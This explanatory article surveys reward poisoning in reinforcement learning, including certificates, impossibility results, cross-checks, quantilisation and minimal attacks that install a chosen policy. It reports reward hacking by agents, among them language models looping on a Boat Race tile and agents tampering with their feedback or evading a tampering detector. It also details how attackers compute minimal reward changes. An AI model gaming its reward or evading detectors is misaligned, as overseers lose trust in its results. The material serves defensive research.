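# What a defender can certify and recover from poisoned rewards

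## Rewards, policies and what it means to recover a true reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. The program, or learner, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Game-playing programs, robots, recommendation systems and language models are all trained partly this way. The reward is easy to write down for a board game. For most other tasks nobody can write it down, so engineers estimate it from what people do, such as what they click or buy, or which of two answers they prefer.

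*Reward poisoning* means altering the rewards, or the data from which the learner estimates them, during training, so that the learner adopts a policy it would not otherwise choose. A poisoned learner keeps the bad policy after the attacker has gone, whereas an attack on a finished system distorts what the system perceives and leaves its policy unchanged. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe recommendation systems and online decision-making platforms as exposed, because their rewards come from human feedback and interaction data that an interested party can manipulate.

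### A task in numbers

The usual model of such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state-action pair. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either deterministically or at random with given probabilities. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

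In a simple example, a news site shows a returning reader one headline per visit. The reader is either satisfied or annoyed (two states), and the site can show a plain headline or a bait headline (two actions). The reward is the average number of clicks. A satisfied reader gives a plain headline 0.6 clicks and stays satisfied, but gives bait 1 click and comes back annoyed. An annoyed reader gives a plain headline 0 clicks and comes back satisfied, but gives bait 0.3 clicks and stays annoyed. The reader starts satisfied, and the discount factor is 0.9.

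The *score* of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ. The multiplication turns the discount weights into shares that add up to one (0.1 for the first visit, 0.09 for the second, 0.081 for the third), so the score is an average, here in clicks per visit. Always showing plain headlines scores 0.6. Always showing bait brings 1 click with weight 0.1 and then 0.3 clicks with the remaining weight of 0.9, which makes 0.37. A mixed policy, bait for satisfied readers and plain headlines for annoyed ones, meets the two states by turns. The first, third, fifth and later odd visits hold 0.526 of the weight, and only they bring clicks, so the score is 0.526. (The one remaining deterministic policy, plain for the satisfied and bait for the annoyed, never meets an annoyed reader and scores 0.6 as well.)

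A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. For the always-bait policy, that is 0.1 on bait to a satisfied reader and 0.9 on bait to an annoyed one. The policy's score is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its share, which Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write as an inner product of the occupancy measure with the reward. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, not on the rewards. An attacker who tampers only with rewards therefore doesn't change it, and a defender who knows the transition probabilities can still compute it for any policy and is uncertain only about the rewards.

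### Three things to recover

For a recommender of this kind, with the user as the state, the item as the action and the click as the reward, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) describes an attack in which the adversary blocks a real click before it reaches the learner or creates a fake one. There are then two reward functions to distinguish. The *true reward*, R, is the standard that matters for the site's behaviour, here the clicks of actual readers. The *observed reward*, R̂, is what the site estimates from its log, its only source of data. Language models are similarly exposed. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could lastingly change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone.

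The most ambitious way to recover from poisoned rewards is to get back the true reward function itself. This matters most when the learner's environment will later change. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learner ranks them A, C, B. The learner correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

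A defender who expects no such change can settle for a good policy, one whose true score is close to the best available. Gleave's learner has such a policy even though its reward function is wrong.

The most modest aim is to find a policy and a guaranteed minimum for its true score. Such a policy may be far from the best. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic give an example with a chain of four states, where the best policy has a true score of 0.34. The attacker's target policy looks best under the poisoned rewards but has a true score of −0.42. They derive a defence policy from the poisoned rewards and an assumption about how the attacker works, and its true score is 0.03. Under that assumption, the defence policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, which the learner can compute. The defender recovers neither R nor the best policy, but avoids more than half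 of the loss from adopting the attacker's policy. Conversely, proving that a policy is close to the best does not prove that it does well, since the best policy may itself score poorly.

### What clean data leave open

R often can't be recovered exactly, even without an attacker. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far infinite, uncorrupted data of various kinds can narrow down the reward, and found that the common kinds always leave some ambiguity. Some of it is obvious. Adding 5 to every reward raises every score by 5, and doubling every reward doubles every score, but neither changes the ranking of policies.

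*Potential shaping* assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted potential added on arriving in a state cancels with the one subtracted on leaving it. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount, −(1 − γ) times the average starting potential. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case in which every state has potential c/(γ − 1).

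In the headline example, giving annoyed readers a potential of 10 and satisfied readers a potential of 0 changes the reward table greatly but leaves the scores unchanged, as the middle column below shows. The right-hand column shows an attack that changes each entry by only 0.05, by blocking some of satisfied readers' clicks on plain headlines and faking some clicks everywhere else.

| | True reward | After shaping | After poisoning |
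|---|---|---|---|
| Plain headline, satisfied reader | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Bait, satisfied reader | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.05 |
| Plain headline, annoyed reader | 0.00 | −10.00 | 0.05 |
| Bait, annoyed reader | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Score:** always plain | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| **Score:** bait, then plain, by turns | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.576 |
| **Score:** always bait | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.420 |

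The attack made the wrong policy rank highest without changing any reward entry by more than 0.05, whereas shaping changed one entry by 10 and did no harm.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) to speed up learning with extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other transformation, apart from positive linear rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. The intermediate potentials cancel when the discounted shaping rewards are summed along a whole path. Single steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy gains by going around the loop.

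In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and a redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair fixed (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). In a table with one entry per state-action pair, like the one above, reward doesn't depend on the next state, so only shaping and scaling apply.

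How much of this freedom the data remove depends on the kind of data. Demonstrations by an optimal expert show which actions are best in the states the expert visits, but little else. Comparisons between pairs of whole trajectories can show more, especially if the human judge errs more often when the two trajectories are closer in value. The error rate then carries information about the size of the difference, whereas an error-free judge supplies only a ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues call leftover ambiguity harmless when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in use. Most kinds of data meet this condition when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons do not, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine how to choose between gambles over them. The condition is also much harder to meet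 if the transition probabilities change between learning and use.

So the sensible target for recovery is R up to changes that preserve the ranking of policies, and entry-by-entry distance is a poor measure of success. The STARC paper points out that a reward function can be far from a large multiple of itself even though both rank policies identically, while a tiny multiple of it is close to the negative of that multiple even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. The paper instead removes shaping and reshuffling, divides by the size of what is left, and then measures a distance. The resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one such distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for the earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues.

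Distances that ignore shaping are of limited help to a poisoned learner. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports an experiment in which random noise gradually came to outweigh shaping in the difference between two rewards, and these distances ended up performing about as well as direct comparison. An attacker who wants to change the ranking has no reason to add shaping, so there may be little of it to remove. All these distances also require the true reward as an input, which the defender doesn't have.

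### A certificate from a known bound

Suppose, though, that the defender knows each entry of the observed reward is within δ of the true one. This is enough for a *certificate*, a guarantee about the true reward or the true score that the defender can compute from its observations and assumptions.

The guarantee concerns sets of nearly best policies. The *epsilon-optimal policy set* of a reward function contains every policy whose score under that reward is within ε of the best. (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, use a version with deterministic policies only and a strict inequality; the argument below needs the boundary included.)

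Write ρ(π) for the true score of a policy π and ρ̂(π) for its observed score. The difference between the two is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the policy's occupancy share times the change in that pair's reward. The shares are non-negative and add up to one, and no change exceeds δ, so

|ρ̂(π) − ρ(π)| ≤ δ for every policy π.

Now let π be any epsilon-optimal policy under the observed reward, and let π* be the truly best policy. Then

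ρ(π) ≥ ρ̂(π) − δ ≥ ρ̂(π*) − ε − δ ≥ ρ(π*) − ε − 2δ.

The first and last steps use the bound on the scores, and the middle one uses the fact that π is within ε of the observed best and hence of π*. So π is (ε + 2δ)-optimal under the true reward. The same reasoning works in the other direction. Let π̂ be the observed best policy. Then

ρ̂(π*) ≥ ρ(π*) − δ ≥ ρ(π̂) − δ ≥ ρ̂(π̂) − 2δ,

and the truly best policy must lie in the observed 2δ-optimal set.

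In the poisoned column of the table, δ is 0.05. The site adopts the alternating policy because it has the highest observed score, 0.576. The certificate limits the policy's true loss to 0.1, and the actual loss is 0.600 − 0.526, or 0.074. The truly best policy must have an observed score of at least 0.476, so the site can rule out always-bait, at 0.42, without seeing R. Always-plain, at 0.55, remains a candidate. If the site's training is imperfect and stops at a policy up to 0.03 below the observed best, the limit on the loss rises to 0.13. The loss would be zero if training stopped at always-plain, but the limit has to hold for every policy where it could stop.

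Neither the δ nor the factor of two can be reduced in general. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves the classical bound on how much errors in a model of an environment can change a policy's value when the transition probabilities are wrong. For errors in the reward alone, its optimal bound is the same as the classical one, which is exactly δ in terms of the score. The headline site almost reaches the limit set by the factor of two. An attacker who moves each entry by 0.037 can reverse the top two policies, and the site then loses 0.0737 against a limit of 0.074.

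The bound on δ also guarantees that the adopted policy's true score is at least its observed score minus δ. Here that minimum is 0.526, which happens to equal the policy's true score. A defender with no further knowledge cannot raise this minimum by being cautious. In the worst case every entry is δ too high, so every policy's score drops by δ. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the best observed score, which naive optimisation already chooses. Any defence that beats naive optimisation must use some further fact about the attack.

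A related certificate covers an attacker who watches the learner and varies the changes from step to step. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. If no single reward changes by more than δ, the estimates end up within δ/(1 − γ) of their true values. The learner therefore still finds the policy that is best under the true rewards whenever δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action in any state. On the headline site, the smallest gap is 0.14, because showing a satisfied reader a plain headline is worth 6 and showing them bait is worth 5.86. The guarantee therefore holds for δ below 0.007, about a fifth of the 0.037 that a fixed change needs to reverse the ranking. Between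 these two values, the certificate gives no guarantee, even though a fixed change would be too small to reverse the ranking.

Whether a given δ is useful depends on the spread of scores. The best and worst policies of the headline site are 0.23 apart, so the certificate rules out no policy once δ reaches 0.115. The defender cannot get δ from the log, because any observed reward is compatible with no tampering and with a great deal of it. If the site knows that true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1, then δ is at most 1, but this only guarantees a loss of at most 2, when no loss can exceed 1 anyway. Even a trustworthy cap on the share of falsified data (the corruption fraction) does not guarantee a small δ. Of 10,000 logged visits, perhaps 100 show bait to an annoyed reader. An attacker who can falsify 1% of the log can falsify all of those visits, and the estimated reward for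 showing bait to an annoyed reader can then be anything.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic note that any guarantee of robustness requires some structural assumption about the attack. Earlier work usually capped the attacker's total cost or the number of training episodes the attacker could corrupt. Banihashem et al. instead assume that the attacker changes the reward no more than its goal requires. Without either kind of assumption, any reward function could be the true reward R.

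## Unrestricted corruption of the reward signal

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that a learner can guarantee little without any assumption about the attack. They then looked for assumptions that allow stronger guarantees.

The *corrupt reward MDP* is an ordinary MDP with a *corruption function* C_s added for each state s. This function turns the state's true reward R(s), which lies between 0 and 1, into the observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)). In a state without corruption, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. (Rewards here belong to states rather than state-action pairs, but this makes little difference, because a larger set of states can record the last action.) Corruption can occur without an attacker. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and then show the maximum, so that C_shower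 turns every true reward into 1. An attacker who can write anything into the log corresponds to the case where C can be any function.

The *regret* of a policy is how much less true reward it earns over t steps than the best policy chosen with knowledge of R. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret over all combinations of true rewards and corruption functions that the learner considers possible.

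### Mirror-image rewards

The *No Free Lunch theorem* for corrupt rewards applies when a learner cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Take any true reward R and corruption function C, and define

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

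The mirror environment produces the observed reward C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original environment. The learner therefore receives the same data in both environments and behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.

Let M be the highest total any policy can collect in the first environment, and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror environment is t − m. The learner's regret is M − G in the first environment and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second. These regrets add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so one is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the environment in which M − m is largest completes the proof.

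On the headline site, the mirror image of the true rewards is 0.4 clicks for a plain headline and 0 for bait when the reader is satisfied, and 1 for plain and 0.7 for bait when the reader is annoyed. Under these rewards always-plain scores 0.4 and always-bait 0.63, so the policy that is best under the true rewards is now the worst. A site that can't tell which table is true can toss a coin between the two policies, which limits its expected regret to 0.115 in either case, half the spread of 0.23. No policy has lower expected regret under both tables. No test of the log can detect the poisoning, because both tables produce the same log.

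One half is the best case for the learner. Suppose it can reach and stay in any of 100 states, and the observed reward is the same in all of them. The true reward may be 1 in a single state and 0 in the others. Any policy spends at most 1% of its time in at least one of the states, and if that state is the rewarding one, the policy loses an average of at least 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. Choosing a state uniformly at random therefore does as well in the worst case as any other policy.

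### A cap on the number of corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict where corruption can occur. In a known set of *safe states*, such as those in which a robot is back in the lab, observed and true rewards agree. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt, and the observed reward in a corrupt state can be anything. They rejected a uniform bound on the size of the error, like the δ behind the certificate for the headline site, because their own examples violate it. The shower, for instance, has the highest possible observed reward and little or no true reward.

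They also make the environment easy. The learner can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are common, in the sense that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Two natural Bayesian learners can still fail almost completely. Both start with a probability for every possible environment and update these probabilities as they observe rewards. One then maximises the expected observed reward, and the other maximises the expected true reward. With n risky states, either can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

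Suppose there are 100 risky states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The first learner settles in the state marked 1. But corruption may have swapped the rewards of this state and the state marked 0.01. The true rewards still satisfy every assumption, and the learner gets 0.01 per step when it could have had 1. The second learner may distrust the highest reward and prefer another state, such as the one marked 0.93, but that state may then be the one with a true reward of 0.01. The same argument works for almost any prior that the learner starts with, because the learner will still prefer one state after it has seen all the observed rewards.

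The Bayesian learner maximises its average true reward over the environments in its prior, so its design is reasonable if corruption occurs with the probabilities that the prior assigns. The worst case matters more against an attacker, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out which state it will prefer and corrupt the reward there.

Maximising observed reward also fails for less fundamental reasons. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a small grid called Boat Race, where stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns reward without completing a lap. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the true reward near 0, while completing laps would have earned about 50. The models showed no such gap before training. Laps would have raised the observed reward too, but the models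 never tried one, so a better search could have helped even without more information about R. The tomato-watering task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is closer to the theorem. Standing on a bucket tile makes all the plants look watered and earns the maximum observed reward, so a better search only makes the outcome worse.

### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it cannot check whether that reward is inflated. With *decoupled feedback*, it can also receive reports about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen how much reward it would get for standing in the shower.

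Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives a report, and not on which state the report describes. All reports received in safe states are correct, as are all those received in risky states, except for at most q of these states. Some reports may be missing. The learner can then recover the true reward function exactly, in a finite expected time, if for every state s′ at least one of two conditions holds:

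- it can receive reports about s′ in at least one safe state;
- it can receive reports about s′ in more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Suppose q = 1 and the robot receives three reports of the shower's reward: 1 in the shower, 0 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The two zeros can't both be wrong, so the true reward is 0. Without the report in the hall, the robot would have one report of each value and couldn't tell which was right. Two reports can be enough if they agree, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

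Once the learner knows R, its average regret falls to zero. But the guaranteed learning time is of little practical use because the proof relies on a random walk that eventually receives every report in every state. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, the upper bound on learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

The number of independent sources matters more than the number of reports, because someone who misjudges showers will misjudge them from every room. For the headline site, a reader survey counts as a second independent source only if the attacker who fakes clicks can't also fake survey answers. Watching a human act is not always enough either, since Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the human's actions reveal a preference only in the one state where the learner misperceives them. Missing reports are less harmful than false ones because the learner knows they are missing.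 *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies this milder problem, in which a monitor may hide a reward, for example because a human supervisor has left the room.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) adapted decoupling to neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a supervisor's approval of the other. The guarantee covers only corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the learner asks about. Tampering then raises approval equally for tampering and non-tampering actions, so its effect on the expected update cancels.

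They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and can also push around the blocks that store its feedback. A standard learner tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average return of 1.0. The two decoupled learners tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes, with returns of 13.7 and 11.9, compared with 14.8 for a learner whose rewards could not be corrupted. Decoupling explains only part of the improvement, because the same two methods without it tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. Much of the improvement came from using approval and optimising only one step ahead, a combination that *MONA* (2025) later developed as a defence against multi-step reward hacking. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed an accurate judge.

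A tampering detector did worse. It caught all the tampering by a separately trained agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Similar states can also serve as a cross-check. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than a known distance between them, and that corrupt states violate this limit more than any others do. Its algorithm ranks states by the size or number of their violations and marks them as corrupt, from the top down, until no violation remains. In two small grids, a learner that trusted the observed rewards collected a true reward of 48. The algorithm matched the 64 collected by a learner trained on the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes. An attack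 that shifts many rewards slightly, such as the change of 0.05 per entry that misleads the headline site, need not make any corrupt state stand out in this way.

### The price of trusted observations

A safe state supplies correct rewards without verification. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked out how many correct rewards a learner needs when it has to verify them. They studied *bandits*, tasks with a single state in which the learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. The attacker sees every choice and reward, and can change any reward to a value between 0 and 1. The learner can verify a round to reveal its true reward, but each verification uses resources.

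Without an attacker, good bandit algorithms have regret of order log T. Rangi and colleagues proved that verifying an expected order log T rounds restores this regret against any attacker, and that no smaller order is enough. The simplest method is to verify every round until the best action is known with confidence 1 − 1/T, then repeat that action and ignore all later rewards, so falsifying them has no effect.

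The number of verifications grows with log T divided by the square of the gap between the best action and its rivals. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.1 clicks between two headlines, this ratio is about 1,400, and the number of verifications is a constant multiple of it. With a gap of 0.01, the ratio is a hundred times larger. If the learner can make at most B verifications and the gap may be arbitrarily small, its worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B), and full recovery is impossible unless B grows in proportion to T.

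The number of rewards the attacker must falsify grows at a similar rate. The attacker can make any good bandit algorithm choose the target action most of the time by setting the reward of every other action to zero. This takes only about log T falsified rewards in expectation, because the algorithm soon stops trying actions that look bad. Defeating UCB, a standard algorithm, requires at least on the order of log T falsified rewards. Rangi and colleagues left open the extension to tasks with many states.

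### Choosing at random among good options

A learner with neither cross-checks nor trusted observations can still avoid being predictable by using *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among options that look good enough instead of taking the one that looks best. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

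In the simplest version by Everitt and colleagues, the learner visits all n states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that none of the states is known to be safe and that the easy-environment assumptions hold. At least (1 − δ)n states then have a true reward of δ or more. The attacker does most damage by making q poor states look good, but the chance of picking one of these is at most q/((1 − δ)n). The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

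δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 for 1%, and 0.75 for 25%. Under the same assumptions, the two Bayesian learners can have a regret close to 1. The guarantee requires the attacker to choose the corrupt states before the random draw, because the randomness is useless if the attacker can wait and corrupt the state that the learner picks.

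Adding random actions to an ordinary learner does not have the same effect as quantilising. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to a corrupt one, random actions mostly lead to the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser is equally likely to choose either state. In most environments, the learner can't stay in one rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general quantiliser for these environments, which chooses among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, but its bound is often weak and it requires far too much computation to use.

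They tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last row is the calculated result of a fair draw between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

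| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Fair draw (calculated) | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.720 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did much better with two or four goal tiles, though individual runs varied widely because a run that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost no true reward. The results with one goal tile are puzzling because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should leave the same two candidates and give about 0.45. The agents evidently did not draw evenly between the two.

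The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because the bound requires that at most five of the 25 tiles have a true reward below 0.2, and the grid has at least 21. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, the regret was 0.85, far above the 0.36 that the formula would give.

Taylor's original version draws on human demonstrations instead of a list of states. It ranks the demonstrated behaviours by observed reward and imitates a random one from the top share p, so no behaviour becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. If the observed reward is never below the true one, and exceeds it by at most k on average across the demonstrations, then it exceeds the quantiliser's true reward by at most k/p on average. For the top 10%, an average error of 0.02 becomes at most 0.2. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this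 guarantee disappears if the observed reward can fall below the true one without limit. An attacker who can lower the rewards of good behaviour that much can therefore remove the guarantee, which leaves plain imitation with the better one.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They beat learners that maximised the flawed reward in all three. Only the quantiliser that copied the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation, and only in one task, a simulated hopping robot. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

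Other work replaces the cap on corrupt states with an assumption about typical behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the observed and true rewards to be correlated over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. If the mean squared error between the two rewards there is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) covers language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. It subtracts a penalty from the estimate when an answer is unlike the model's usual ones. This can guard against errors on unusual answers, but an attacker who poisons the rewards of ordinary answers would avoid the penalty.

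## The smallest reward change that installs a chosen policy

Much of the work on reward poisoning studies an attacker with a narrower aim than one who may write anything into the log. This attacker wants the learner to adopt a single *target policy* π† while changing the rewards as little as possible, because small changes are harder to notice.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a learner that works from a fixed log. The learner averages the logged rewards for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the same log, and computes the best policy. The attacker can change only the logged rewards, but can still install any policy if the log contains every state-action pair at least once.

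The proof constructs an attack. Every table of long-run action values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards, because the reward for an action is its long-run value minus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The attacker can therefore write down a table in which the target action is worth ε in every state and every other action is worth 0, and work back to the rewards: (1 − γ)ε for the target actions and −γε for the rest. (An attacker who can change rewards only through a few linear features doesn't have this freedom.)

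The ready-made attack ignores the true rewards, so it usually changes them more than necessary. Ma and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, where staying earns a reward of 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.9, this attack changes the four rewards by a Euclidean length of 2.69 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The smallest attack swaps the rewards for moving and staying in both states, a change of length 2.

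Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, instead required the target policy to win by a fixed amount in score. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε† for every other deterministic policy π.

The double bars denote the size of the change, which is its Euclidean length unless stated otherwise. The number ε† is the *attack margin*. It must be positive because a learner that finds two policies tied for best may pick the one the attacker doesn't want. The solution is the *minimal perturbation*. To compute it, the attacker must know the true rewards and transition probabilities, which is a strong assumption, but doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm.

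### Why it is enough to check the neighbours

The target policy has to beat every other deterministic policy, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the *neighbour policies*, which differ from the target policy in the action taken in exactly one state. This reduces the number of constraints from |A|^|S| − 1 to |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 100 states and two actions, the attacker checks 100 policies instead of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The first proof covered long-run average rewards, and *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to discounted rewards.

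In an MDP where every state gets visited, a target policy that beats every neighbour by at least ε† also beats every other policy by at least ε†. A neighbour is a policy that differs from the target in exactly one state. No change of action in a single state improves the target, so the target is optimal. Now take a policy π that differs from it in several states. The target's lead over π is a weighted sum over these states. Each term is the long-run gain from taking the target's action once in that state and following π afterwards, weighted by the share of time the target policy spends there. The target is optimal, so the sum can't be negative, and at least one term is zero or more. Switching π to the target's action in that state doesn't lower its score and leaves one fewer difference. Repeating this until one difference is left produces a neighbour that scores at least as much as π. Since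 that neighbour scores at least ε† less than the target, so does π.

The attack leaves the transition probabilities alone, so the attacker can compute all the occupancy measures in advance. Each constraint then requires a weighted sum of the entries of R̂, with known weights, to be at least ε†. The reward tables that satisfy all the constraints form a convex region with flat sides, and the attacker needs the point in this region nearest to R. Under Euclidean distance there is exactly one such point, and standard software finds it quickly. Banihashem and colleagues needed 0.13 seconds on a laptop for a chain of 100 states. If the attacker also changes the transition probabilities, the occupancy measures become unknowns that multiply the rewards, so the problem is harder and in general no longer convex. An attack on the transitions alone may have no solution.

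### States that the target policy never visits

The two ways of setting the margin differ in how they treat rare states. For a neighbour policy that takes another action in state s, the target's lead in score is

(the neighbour's share of time in s) × (the lead of the target's action over the other action in long-run value).

If the neighbour spends 1% of its time in s, a lead of 0.1 in score requires a lead of 10 in long-run value. The less time the neighbour spends in s, the more the attacker has to change the rewards, and if neither policy visits s, no change is large enough.

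The headline site has such a state. Suppose an attacker wants the policy of always showing plain headlines to beat every other policy by some margin. A policy that shows bait only to annoyed readers never meets an annoyed reader, so it ties with always-plain under every reward table. Rakhsha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that every policy visits every state with positive frequency. The version by Ma and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, because it requires the chosen policy to lead in long-run value in every state, visited or not. The attacker's reward change must therefore also make the chosen policy beat policies that differ from it only in states that are never visited.

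Banihashem and colleagues, in their work on reward design, avoid both problems by rewriting the constraint in terms of epsilon-optimal policy sets. Let OPT(R̂) contain every deterministic policy whose observed score is less than ε† below the best. The attacker's problem becomes to

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to: every policy in OPT(R̂) agrees with π† in all the states that π† visits.

In an ergodic environment this is the same problem as before, because a policy is alone in the set exactly when it beats all others by at least ε†. On the headline site, the set may now contain both policies that show satisfied readers plain headlines. When some states go unvisited, the neighbour method no longer gives an exact solution. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximation, whose reward change is longer than the smallest one by at most an amount they can calculate. This bound grows with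 the margin and with the rarity of the states concerned.

### Ruling out actions instead of choosing a policy

The rewritten constraint also covers a benign use of the same technique. A designer who knows that some actions are unsafe in some states, such as stepping towards the edge of a cliff, might want to change the rewards as little as possible so that every nearly best policy avoids them. Banihashem and colleagues call this *admissible policy teaching*, and its constraint is that OPT(R̂) contains only admissible policies.

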